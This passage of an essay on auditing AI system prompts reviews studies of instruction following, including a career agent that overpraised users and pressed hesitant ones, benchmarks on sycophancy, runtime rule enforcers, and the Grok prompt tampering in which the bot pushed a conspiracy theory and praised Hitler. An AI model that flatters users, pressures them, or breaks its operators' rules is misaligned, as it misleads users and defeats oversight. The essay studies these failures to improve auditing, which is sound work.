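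Coding the rest by hand would have taken too long, so Nepal and colleagues tested four language models against the turns on which both people had agreed. They used one model for ten codes and a more capable one for the two hardest, including "challenge". As a check, both models coded the entire set, and they agreed well on the ten codes. The coding of "challenge" has the weakest evidence behind it, because the agreed turns included few examples of it and left out the disputed ones.

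### Which rules the agent followed

The two prompts contained checkable rules and manner rules. A checkable rule, such as a limit of two sentences per reply, has a clear test that anyone can apply to a transcript. A manner rule, such as "challenge gently", describes how to behave, and deciding whether the agent followed it takes judgement. The table shows each prompt's instructions and what the agent did.

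| Subject | First prompt | Agent's behaviour | Second prompt | Agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length | Be concise | 3.8 sentences on average | One or two sentences | 72% of replies complied |
| Ending | Fixed procedure | Followed in 97% of sessions | Fixed procedure | Followed in 98% of sessions |
| Advice | Offer suggestions | In 20% of turns | Not mentioned | In 8% of turns |
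| Questions | One at a time | 39% of turns asked several | No limit | 42% of turns asked several |
| User's responses | At least 15 a session | 7% of sessions reached 15 | No minimum | 14.2 a session on average |
| Praise | Don't overdo it | In 84% of turns | Don't praise automatically | In 52% of turns |
| Challenge | Not mentioned | In 1.1% of turns | Ask gently challenging questions | In 1.2% of turns |

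Nepal and colleagues conclude that every rule the agent followed was checkable, and that it followed no rule about manner. But the agent did not consistently follow every checkable rule. It broke the easily checked rule "one question at a time" in about two turns out of five, and in the first run it let 93% of sessions end before the participant had given the required 15 responses. Its compliance with the length limit fell from 82% of replies early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn.

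A clear test therefore makes disobedience easy to discover, though it doesn't make a model obey. Someone with a spreadsheet could have found the short sessions in an afternoon, while finding the missing challenges took a codebook, two trained people and two language models.

Whether the agent broke the rule on praise depends partly on how the rule is read. The second prompt told it not to be "overly agreeable or automatically validate everything the user says", and the agent gave praise in only half of all turns. About 40% of that praise was a brief opener such as "Great". Nepal and colleagues therefore tested whether the praise was automatic by comparing how often it followed different kinds of message. The agent praised participants about half the time whether they were exploring options, describing a bad day, changing their minds or typing a few words, and somewhat more often after they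 committed to something. Its praise hardly depended on what they had said, which is close to what the prompt's author wanted to prevent.

The stronger wording may still have had some effect, since praise fell from 84% of turns to 52% between the two runs. The instruction to challenge had no visible effect, as the agent challenged participants in about 1% of turns whether or not the prompt mentioned it. In the second run, it made roughly 80 challenges in 457 sessions, and 55% of participants never received one. Counting every turn that the two human coders disputed would raise the rate to perhaps one turn in ten, which is still low for something the prompt named as part of the agent's basic way of asking questions.

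An auditor using AISPA, which labels instructions as protective or problematic, might well have marked both of these rules in the second prompt as protective. Those labels would have described the stated intent fairly but given a false picture of the product. Nothing in the wording distinguishes these rules from the ones that worked, except that nobody could count compliance with them.

The agent's behavior varied widely between users, even with the same prompt. In the second run, it praised one participant in 24% of its turns and another in 73%. A reader who correctly predicted the overall rate of praise would still have been far off for many participants.

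### A rule that the agent followed

One instruction that the agent followed was linked to a worse outcome. The script for each activity required the agent to have the participant settle on one goal, one obstacle, one strategy or a set of steps. When a participant said she wanted to combine two options or didn't know, the agent almost always asked again. The form had questions about the same decisions, but participants answered each question only once and could write anything.

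This happened after 15.3% of the 1,145 demands that received a reply. Just over half of the repeated demands produced a decision, but participants were less certain of these decisions, averaging 3.82 out of 5 compared with about 4.3 for others. One repeated demand in nine led the participant to describe obstacles or frustration instead. The agent also often biased the choice, since 45% of its demands came with praise, for instance for one of the options.

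Participants who received more demands reported more doubt about their career plans at the end of the study. An increase of one standard deviation in demands was associated with a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt, after Nepal and colleagues adjusted for each participant's age, gender and initial doubt. The amount of praise wasn't reliably linked to any outcome, though they had considered it a likely cause.

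Indecision may instead cause the demands, since someone who can't choose gets asked again and may well finish in doubt for the same reason she couldn't choose. Adjusting for doubt at the start deals with only part of this problem. The link was also the only one of 32 that held up, in a group of 107 people, and it was weaker and not significant in the smaller student run. Nepal and colleagues had written down two related predictions in advance, including that people under more pressure would keep more career options open, and both failed. They call decision pressure the best-supported explanation but not a proven cause, which seems about right. An experiment that randomly varied how often the agent repeats a question could test whether it is a cause fairly easily.

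Even if the finding is only a possibility, it matters to anyone who audits prompts. A reader would have had little reason to object to an instruction to help someone choose a goal, especially when a form that asked for the same thing was harmless. The problem seems to arise in conversation, where the agent waits for an answer and asks again. A reader can predict that the agent will demand decisions but still not foresee how repeated demands will affect a hesitant person. A model that follows its prompt does not protect users if the prompt's author has misjudged what is good for them.

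### Turning a manner rule into a checkable one

Nepal and colleagues recommend writing rules that somebody can verify from transcripts, and then verifying them. They offer rewrites of the two manner rules that fared worst:

| Original rule | Suggested rewrite | What the rewrite loses |
|---|---|---|
| Don't be overly agreeable or praise automatically | At most one affirming clause per turn, and none in a turn that asks for a decision | Whether the praise is deserved |
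| Ask gently challenging questions | A second model writes one counterpoint per session, and the system logs its delivery | Whether the challenge is gentle, apt and well timed |

The first rewrite would catch some real problems, such as praise for one option in a request to choose. But an agent that began every other reply with "That's a solid plan" would pass, even though the original rule was about exactly this kind of automatic praise. An agent that gave two specific compliments to someone who had finally applied for a job would fail. The rewrite for challenges has a similar gap, because a pointless or hurtful counterpoint would satisfy it.

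The rewritten rules are also harder to check than they look. Software can count sentences, but someone has to decide what counts as an affirming clause. The two human coders reached a kappa of 0.72 on praise, which is good agreement, but they still disagreed on some cases. They agreed much less on challenge, which the second rewrite asks people to log.

Nepal and colleagues haven't tested the rewritten rules and don't promise that a model would follow them better. They argue that somebody would notice when a model broke one. That is a good reason to adopt checkable rules for monitoring, but they are a poor replacement for the originals in a static audit. "At most one affirming clause" could come from a wish for honest feedback or just for shorter replies, and a reader can tell which from the original wording, "do not be overly agreeable." An author could keep both, with the manner rule as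 the stated reason and the count as a test of one part of it.

A similar approach works for the demand to decide. Nepal and colleagues suggest that the agent ask for each decision once and accept "I'm not sure" as an answer. This rewrite loses little, because the patience they want the agent to show someone who hesitates consists largely of not asking again.

Some developers have stopped relying on the prompt for the rules they care about most. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor that has to help students without solving the problem for them. Even a capable model doesn't do this reliably when a frustrated student presses it. In each turn, ordinary software caps the tutor's help at one of eight levels. A detector removes solution code, and a separate model checks risky replies before they are sent. A reader who saw only the tutor's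 prompt would therefore learn little about why it withholds answers. The tutor met all four acceptance criteria, although the students in the evaluation were scripted characters.

### Do current models follow manner rules better?

Nepal and colleagues present their figures for GPT-4o as a dated baseline, and more recent results at first seem to contradict them. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conversations in which users or system prompts set several requirements. The models met 90.6% of semantic instructions, such as keeping a persona, tone or scope, but only 37.5% of the format constraints that a program can check. The career agent, by contrast, followed its format rules much better than its rules about manner.

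Much of the difference probably comes from what the rules required. The format constraints in ComplexIF are deliberately awkward, such as requiring a certain word at an exact position in the reply. A two-sentence limit is far easier to follow. Many of the semantic instructions come naturally to a model, such as staying in character as a tour guide, but a model told to challenge people has to act against a strong habit of agreeing with them.

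The two studies also measure different things. ComplexIF gives a model credit whenever its reply satisfies an instruction, even if the model would have written the same reply without that instruction. Yang and colleagues found that models meet many unstated requirements by default, so a high ComplexIF score shows that replies usually match the instructions, but not how much the instructions contributed. The career trial compared prompts with and without the instruction to challenge, so its result on that rule is better evidence of the instruction's effect.

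The scores for semantic instructions also depend on the judge. When Xu and colleagues had three language models mark the same replies, a model's score varied by 7.1 points on average between judges. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on this part of the benchmark, but it had also written the tasks, filtered out those it couldn't solve and served as one of the three judges. The rankings hardly changed between judges, but a better test of a manner rule would have people judge at least a sample of the replies, as the career audit did.

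The models tested in ComplexIF met every semantic instruction in 53.0% to 76.5% of tasks, which had an average of 6.8 instructions each. This is somewhat better than the 50% expected of a model that meets each of seven instructions 90.6% of the time, if its failures are unrelated. On tasks with 15 to 20 instructions, the models met every one in an average of only 28.3% of tasks. Of the 1,471 tasks, 529 included a system prompt, and few commercial system prompts have 20 or fewer instructions. So even if a model is likely to follow any particular rule in a system prompt, a reader may be wrong to expect it to follow them all.

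Flattery, the habit that the career prompt failed to stop, is still common in some newer models. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) compares subjects that have right answers with subjects that don't, and reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of responses on moral reasoning, against 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. On moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 67.7%. These figures don't measure how well the models obey an instruction to stop. Still, career plans are more like moral questions than like chemistry, so an author who writes "do not be overly agreeable" for a career adviser is probably working against the model's tendency to overpraise.

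The newest models may need the instruction less. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60 for sycophancy and Opus 5 an average of 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Each average covers about 4,000 automated investigations. Anthropic was assessing its own products, though, and because each average covers many kinds of conversation, it could be low even if sycophancy were much more common in one of them.

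Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main reason models break their instructions. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) describes models that develop ideas over several turns under fixed constraints. When asked, the models could restate the constraints almost perfectly, even in runs where they were breaking them. Under prompts that applied pressure, the share of runs with poor adherence rose from 42.1% after one turn to 86.8% after five for Gemini Flash-Lite, but never exceeded 21.1% for GPT-5.4. To predict what a prompt will do, a reader therefore has to know which model will receive it. Asking the model to repeat its rules would be a poor test, since it can repeat them correctly and still break them.

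Predictions based on text conversations may also fail when users send pictures. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) finds that models which follow system messages well in text do not necessarily do so when the conversation includes images. Its test cases include users who try to get round a rule by giving a personal excuse, claiming authority or saying the matter is urgent. Customers will try all of these with the refund assistant, often while attaching a photograph of a broken zip.

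## What does a specification guarantee when a model interprets it?

One version of the shop's payment rule was a line of code that paid a refund if `amount <= 100`. The programming language defines `<=`, so anyone who knows the language can work out that the program will not pay a request for £100.01. If a computer ran the line and paid that request, the computer would have a bug.

The same line in a system prompt has no definition behind it. A language model calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, given everything that comes before, and the software around it picks from those possibilities. The assistant's reply is therefore a draw from a distribution:

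p(output | prompt, conversation; model)

This distribution depends on the prompt, the conversation and the model. The customer writes much of the conversation, and the company can replace the model next month. Software can make the reply mostly repeatable by always picking the most probable text, but that reply may still differ from what a reader of the prompt would expect.

An auditor who reads "pay refunds of up to £100" gives the words their ordinary English meaning, while a model's interpretation depends on what its training has connected with them. The two interpretations usually agree, or prompts would be useless, but nothing in the text guarantees it. Changing the model can therefore change the effect of a prompt that nobody has edited.

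### The same rules in other words

In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) tested how much the effect of a fixed set of rules depends on how they are expressed. The rules came from the Claude Code prompt whose conflicts *Arbiter* lists. Of the prompt's 56 blocks, 22 could be removed without breaking the tools or the security policy, and Mason wrote one test message for each. Gemini Flash 2.0 translated the prompt into Mandarin, French and Spanish. Four models then received each version, while the test messages stayed in English. The table gives the average score for following the rules, where 1 is perfect.

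| Model | English | Mandarin | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.774 | 0.736 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.755 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.799 | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.757 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.726 | 0.819 | 0.753 | 0.788 |

Scores on single rules can differ much more than the averages do. One test used Claude Code's conflicting rules on the to-do tool, which include a ban on using it during commits. Haiku scored 1.00 for obeying the ban when the prompt was in English, but 0.00 when it was in Mandarin. Mason first reports the opposite pattern for Gemini but later gives it 0.00 on this test in every language, so only the Haiku result is of much use.

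Some of the differences come from the translations themselves. "Explore" is the name of a tool in the English prompt, but the Spanish translation turned it into an ordinary verb, and Haiku's score for using that tool fell from 1.00 to 0.22. The Mandarin translation put the word for "prefer" in bold, and Haiku's score on that rule rose from 0.50 to 1.00. No native speaker checked the translations, so other errors in them may explain other results.

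Still, neither bolding a word nor padding the prompt changes what a rule requires. Mason added meaningless filler, which a human reviewer would have skipped, to the Mandarin prompt until it was as long as the English one. Haiku's score on the Explore rule dropped from 1.0 to 0.28, while Gemini's score on a rule about communicating in plain text rose from 0 to 1.

Deleting rules also had effects that a reader could hardly foresee. Deleting any one of the 22 blocks lowered Haiku's overall score in English, but for most blocks the same deletion raised it in Spanish. Deleting the rule against giving time estimates, for example, lowered the score by 0.140 in English and raised it by 0.078 in Spanish.

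Mason attributes this to social register, the idea that a command carries a different force in different languages. He recommends stating facts ("TodoWrite: disabled") instead of giving orders ("NEVER use TodoWrite"). When Mason rewrote the commit rule as a list of facts, the variation in scores between languages fell by 81%, and Haiku's score in Mandarin rose from 0.00 to 1.00.

The rewrite clearly helped Haiku, but the change in register may not be the reason. The new version also dropped the conditional wording and set the rule out as a list, and either change might have been enough. Mason's sorting of the 22 rules suggests that the conditions mattered. The rules that varied most between languages had the form "when X, do Y, not Z". The steadier group, which Mason calls declarative, includes plain orders such as "don't do X". If conditional rules are more fragile, a team that has just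 written out its preconditions may have made its prompt less reliable.

The experiment was also small. Each rule had one test message, sent to each model three times with the randomness turned down, so three identical results are little more evidence than one. The p-value of 0.045 for the rewrite is 1 in 22, the lowest possible in a comparison with 21 other rules. Haiku and Gemini Flash were not their makers' strongest models, and Mason did not vary the order of the rules. The findings are good evidence that changes a reader would ignore can alter what a model does, but they are too limited to show how often this happens with the best models.

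Newer models don't reliably solve the problem. *ContractBench* (2026) tests whether agents follow the conditions attached to a tool's output, for example that a code expires or must be copied exactly. Ordinary software grades its 33 tasks. Four GPT versions scored 23%, 71%, 49% and 75%. Upgrading from the second to the third would have reduced compliance by almost a third, even with the same instructions.

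### Three judges and one specification

Those experiments measured models' behavior, but a model can interpret a rule correctly and still break it. To test interpretation separately, researchers can ask several models whether a reply they didn't write complies with a specification.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's *Model Spec*. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve the company's computing costs. The answers of twelve models from four companies diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. Much of that divergence probably reflects the companies' different aims in training, so it is weak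 evidence of how models interpret the same document.

Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the complete *Model Spec* with a request and an OpenAI model's response, and judged whether the response complied. Across 5,000 responses, Claude flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Claude and o3 reached the same verdict 67.5% of the time. If each had flagged responses at random at its own rate, they would have agreed about 51% of the time. Agreement among all three models was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.42.

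In one disputed case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The response provided one without false statements. o3 judged that it complied, because users are allowed to ask for this and the science in it was correct. Claude judged that it broke the factual accuracy requirement by leaving out two well-established theories. People could easily disagree in the same way. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations of the principles, not from carelessness.

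The requests were designed to be difficult, so the judges would presumably agree more often about ordinary ones. Newer judges might agree more too. But a better judge can't recover a decision that the specification's writers never made, and they seem not to have decided whether omission counts as inaccuracy.

Judges can unanimously find responses compliant with a specification even when the responses differ in important ways. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges found all the responses compliant, although a frightened user would care a great deal whether the model offered alternatives.

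### Borrowing from the courts

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) takes some of the methods courts use to resolve disputed wording and tries them on models. In its opening example, the wording of one law supports two opposite decisions. GPT-4 controls a lift under Asimov's law that a robot may not, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm. A passenger tells it that a deadly virus has put the city under lockdown. When a couple asks to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locks them in, but it later lets them out on the ground that keeping them there risks more harm than good.

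For their experiment, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a list of principles used in training. Five open models judged whether replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model dissented in more than 85% of them.

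They then took the five most disputed rules and told the judges how to read them. Twelve strategies came from legal practice. A narrow strategy keeps to the words, for example, and a broad one looks to the rule's purpose. To measure disagreement, they used entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of judges who gave verdict y. With logarithms to base 2, D is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. Judges without a strategy had the highest or nearly the highest entropy on all five rules. Many strategies reduced disagreement on the rule about making assumptions about the user, but only a few reduced it on the rule about humanity's benefit.

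The shop could use the same idea. Its prompt says that faulty goods have no time limit, but a zip that breaks after eight weeks of wear might be a fault on a broad reading and wear and tear on a narrow one. If the manager adds "read 'faulty' broadly, because we want to keep customers", an auditor learns something about her purpose, and different models may interpret the rule more similarly.

But five models could all adopt a reading that the manager would reject, and D would still be 0. The model also has to interpret the added sentence. Courts have rules of reading, but they also publish reasons, hear appeals and follow earlier decisions. If an assistant treats a broken zip as a fault on Monday, that sets no precedent for Tuesday's conversation.

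### Does structure improve compliance?

A structured prompt may be easier to check, but a model still has to interpret it. Mason's rewrites of the commit rule are a small direct test of whether structure also makes the model follow the rules more closely. Mason tried the list of facts and a bracketed block with a compact list, both of which were tidier than the original and asked for the same things. The list of facts reduced the variance between languages by 81%. The bracketed block reduced it by only 38%, and its effect was not statistically significant.

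Gemini scored zero with all three versions in that experiment, which also shows a weakness in the measure. A model that breaks a rule in every language has no variance, so a low score can mean that a model consistently follows the rule or consistently breaks it.

Structure can therefore change what a model does, but someone has to test a given layout on a given model to find out whether it does. A heading such as "Preconditions" or a line that looks like code doesn't by itself force the model to comply. If the refund assistant's prompt contains `if amount <= 100`, the model will probably treat it as a limit, for the same reason it would probably respect that limit written as a sentence.

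### Interpreted and enforced clauses

An interpreted clause in a specification takes effect only if the model understands and follows it. An enforced clause is one that ordinary software outside the model checks or imposes. Both may have the same wording. A £100 payment limit is interpreted if it is in the prompt and enforced if it is in the payment software, which rejects a £101 payment whatever the model has written.

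The refund rules could have either kind of clause in most places:

| Condition | Enforced version | Interpreted version |
|---|---|---|
| £100 or less | Payment software rejects larger sums | The model compares the sum with the limit in its prompt |
| Delivered within 30 days | Software reads the date in the order record | The model relies on the customer's account |
| Verified order | Software matches the order to the login | The model decides whether the customer is convincing |
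| Faulty goods | None, unless staff record an inspection | The model looks at a photograph |

Small error rates add up when a model interprets several clauses. Suppose, for illustration, that a model judges each of the first three conditions correctly 98% of the time and that its errors are independent. It then gets all three right in 0.98³ ≈ 94% of cases, so about 59 requests in every 1,000 involve at least one mistake. If the errors tend to occur together, the model gets all three right more often, but never more than 98% of the time. If software checks the limit and the delivery date, the model only has to interpret "verified", and the rate rises to 98%, assuming that the software and its records are right. Even a high average accuracy may not stop a thief, who can try different stories until one works.

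Companies can buy the enforcing software. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a gateway from Amazon's cloud business that allows or refuses each request an agent makes to its tools. Its rules are written in Cedar, a language for permissions. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, refunds must be "limited to $500 or less", but the Cedar rule requires `context.input.amount < 500`, so a refund of exactly $500 fails the rule even though it meets the requirement.

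The slip is trivial, but a reader can identify it with certainty without running anything, because `<` has a defined meaning. Static audits work well on enforced clauses. AWS lets teams write rules in ordinary language and converts them to Cedar automatically, so someone who can read Cedar needs to audit the result.

An enforced clause is only as reliable as the information it receives. According to AWS's *policy schema constraints*, the only context these rules can use is the input that the agent sends to the tool. A rule can check the amount of a refund because the refund tool needs that amount as input. It can check whether an order is verified only if the tool has a field for that, and if the model fills in the field, the rule depends on the model's judgment. Three refunds of £80 would also pass a £100 limit unless the input included a running total. An auditor should therefore ask where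 each input to an enforced clause comes from.

Cedar does settle the gap in the shop's eight-case table. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the system refuses any request that no rule permits, so it would refuse a small, verified refund after 30 days. That answer is definite, but it is wrong for the customer with the £80 coat, whom the manager would want to pay. It could also surprise a reader that Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation, even one meant to forbid something.

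### Checking declared rules while the system runs

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a more general system for enforcing rules on an agent as it works. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and what to do if they hold. Their example is a user who asks an assistant to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the assistant may one day meet another Bob, so a rule covers transfers to people outside the family:

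```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before any transfer, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the recipient isn't one, the software pauses and asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the action, carry out a different one, or have a language model examine the situation and decide. The refund assistant would need a different response, because its user is the customer, who would confirm her own refund. The shop could instead stop the payment and send the case to staff.

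Wang and colleagues report that their rules, which took milliseconds to check, prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that write and run code. The rules also eliminated every hazardous action in household-style robot tasks and kept self-driving cars from breaking traffic law in every test where they otherwise would have.

These results depend on having the right rules. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules for the robot tasks, 95.56% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 70.96% of the hazards. In the driving tests, rules from o1 prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. Software applied the rules faithfully in each case, but it couldn't protect against hazards the rules didn't cover.

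A reader of an AgentSpec rule also has to check how the conditions it names are implemented. `is_to_family_member` might look up a list the user has approved or guess from a surname, and the rule is the same either way. The rule's last step can also be to have a language model examine the situation. The outcome then depends on the model's interpretation, even though the step is written in the same formal syntax as an order to stop.

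Many rules concern a sequence of actions more than any single one. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) contrasts AgentSpec, which tests the current situation, with the paper's own system, ContrAgent, which checks an agent's whole series of tool calls. ContrAgent's rules are contracts much like Meyer's, each with an assumption and a guarantee. For refunds, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and the guarantee that the agent pays only within the authorised limit. If the service fails, ContrAgent records a broken assumption rather than a violation by the agent.

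ContrAgent can count, so within one session it could stop the second £80 refund on an order. It can also require approval before payment. It is less able to enforce actions that an agent must take eventually. Suppose the shop wants every refusal to be followed by a notice about appeals. In ContrAgent's temporal logic, this is G(refusal → F(notice)), where G means "at all times" and F means "at some later point". After a refusal, the rule is neither kept nor broken, because the notice may still come. If the conversation ends without one, the software records a failure, but there was no forbidden action for it to block.

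The conditions also have to be simple enough for software to test, such as whether the agent called a tool, whether a number is below a limit or whether the reply matches a pattern of characters. Software can check that a reply contains the word "appeal", but not whether the customer would understand the explanation or whether the agent followed an instruction to challenge someone gently.

Xiao and colleagues report that ContrAgent was competitive with model judges and other guardrails on four benchmarks, gave the same verdict every time and was far faster. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, a company. The drawback for human readers is that ContrAgent's contracts use a logic closely related to those that people often misread in experiments by Siu, Greenman and their colleagues.

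### The argument from Rice's theorem

Some writers argue that verification faces a mathematical barrier as well as these practical ones. Their argument combines a result about prompts with a much older result about programs.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that prompting is Turing-complete. They designed a single transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that can in principle compute anything a computer can if it is given the right prompt. The prompt is a program for a very simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. The machine has seven kinds of instruction: stop, move left, move right, write 0, write 1, jump if the current cell is 0, and jump if it is 1. The transformer writes out each step so that it can work out from its own text what is on the tapes.

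The older result, Rice's theorem, applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others don't. It shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has that property.

To see why, suppose a checker could read any program and determine whether it ever approves a refund of more than £100. For any program Q, we could write a new one that runs Q and then approves a £101 refund. The new program breaks the limit if Q finishes and never does if Q runs forever, so we could use the checker to determine whether Q finishes. Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that for every program.

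If prompts can express every program, no procedure can decide for every prompt whether the system will stay within its limit. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI in general and concludes that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over all possible inputs.

The mathematics is sound, but it describes idealised machines. Qiu and colleagues' transformer calculates with perfect accuracy, can write as many steps as it needs, and was constructed by hand to run these programs. A real model rounds its numbers and can take in only a limited amount of text. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed numerical precision is not Turing-complete. It can't even evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, partly because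 rounding eventually makes different positions in the text look the same. This doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues' proof, which lets the precision grow with the length of the task.

Qiao and colleagues also prove that such transformers become Turing-complete again when they work in a loop with tools and a memory that can grow without limit. The refund assistant is an agent with tools, so the theoretical argument applies to it better than to a bare model. But the shop's storage is finite too, so Rice's theorem does not apply, and someone could in principle settle any question about the system by trying every input. An auditor could not do this in practice, because a customer's message of 1,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10^5000 forms.

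A more important objection is that the theorem only rules out a procedure that works for every program, while an auditor needs an answer about one. People often prove things about particular programs, as Hoare did for a division program. Some facts about particular prompted systems are also easy to establish. For example, an assistant with no access to payments can't issue a refund, whatever its prompt contains.

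Prompts are harder to verify than ordinary code because their instructions have no exact definition of what they make a model do. Hoare could reason from the exact meaning of each command in a program. Nobody has a comparable account of how a trained model gets from the sentence "pay only verified orders" to a payment. Rice's theorem can't explain the difference, since it applies equally to ordinary code, and an auditor would need such an account even if the model were small enough that the theorem didn't apply.

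### Giving up expressiveness

Language designers can avoid the theorem by restricting what a language can express. *Cedar* (2024) describes a design that balances what rules can express against how well software can analyse them. Cedar's rules translate into logical formulas that a solver can always decide. *How We Built Cedar* explains how the solver can search for a request that one set of rules allows and another refuses. If the manager raises the limit from £100 to £150, she can use this search to confirm that nothing else has changed for every possible request, including those she didn't think to test. No such search is possible for two versions of a prose prompt, but a prose prompt can use words like "reasonable", which Cedar has no way to express.

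*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) extends the idea to everything an agent does. The agent's program can run any computation, but it can act only by submitting a finite record of the proposed action, with the target and the details. Separate software allows the action, refuses it or passes it to a person, and logs the decision. Rice's theorem covers the question of whether an agent will always stay within its refund limit, but not whether a single request is for £100 or less. If every payment has to pass that check, there is no need to answer the first question by analysing the agent's program.

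The manager can also use the log to test a proposed rule on last week's requests and see which decisions would change. McCann, who works for Mashin, the system's developer, supports the design with 454 machine-checked theorems. These prove that no action bypasses the check, but they can't show that £100 was the right limit.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) reach a similar position from theory in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, and argue for building systems from operations already proven safe. This advice is practical for a refund limit but much harder to follow for the assistant's conversation, since nobody has a proven operation for explaining a policy fairly.

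Even with a perfect payment gate, an assistant could wrongly tell a customer that she has no right to a refund, or keep asking for more proof of purchase until she gives up. If she gives up, the assistant never requests a payment, so the gate has nothing to block. Software could inspect the assistant's messages before sending them, but it would need a rule for what counts as misleading or unreasonable.

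## Is the published prompt the one that is running, and is it all of it?

Suppose the refund shop posts its assistant's rules on its website. A customer can look for gaps and contradictions in them, but she has to take the shop's word that the assistant receives this text and nothing else. Readers of Grok's prompts were in the same position after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing them in May 2025. Within two months, Grok had twice behaved in ways the published text didn't explain.

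### The altered prompt of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, the Grok bot that replies to posts on the social network X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in unrelated conversations. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes a user who asked about a picture of a dog and got a long reply about killings of white farmers. xAI later said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. that day. According to Neowin, the person bypassed xAI's review process, and xAI didn't name them.

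xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share files along with a history of their edits. It also promised that no employee would be able to change a prompt without review, and that a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* describes the published versions as essentially technical instructions, with no evidence of influence on the content of answers. But xAI had already restored the prompt, so a clean text is what a reader would expect to find whatever had happened on 14 May. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, couldn't use the altered prompt in their research on political steering because xAI never made it public. The nearest thing to a copy is Grok's own account of its temporary instructions, which reportedly included scepticism about "mainstream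 narratives". A model can repeat its prompt accurately, but it can also make one up.

Someone who opened the repository in late May could read Grok's restored instructions and compare later versions with them, but couldn't find out how the altered prompt was worded, who wrote it, or whether the new review process worked.

She also had reason to doubt that the prompt explained everything. In February, a change to the prompt led Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee and removed the instruction. In tests that April, Grok still didn't repeat its earlier criticism of the two men, even though xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected xAI was using other controls, such as further training. An xAI engineer replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such controls.

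### The July edits

In early July, xAI added two controversial instructions to the published prompt. Grok was to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and it "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) dates the change to Monday 7 July, and PolitiFact dates it to the holiday weekend before. On 8 July, the Grok bot on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

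Neumann and colleagues, in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, reproduce four of the edits that followed:

| Date | Edit | What a reader might infer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | xAI deletes the sentence on "politically incorrect" claims | That sentence caused the outburst |
| 12 July | xAI adds "Your response can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated" | xAI still wants Grok to be blunt, but less insistently |
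| 15 July | xAI deletes lines on dry humour, vulgarity and not parroting "the crap from context" | The bot's tone was part of the problem |
| 15 July | xAI adds that answers must not come from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI" | Grok had been deferring to Musk |

The 12 July edit changed an encouragement to make such claims ("should not shy away from") into permission to make them ("can be"). A third version, quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, kept the original encouragement but required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The repository contains prompts for both the Grok chat assistant and the bot on X, so a reader has to check which product each file belongs to.

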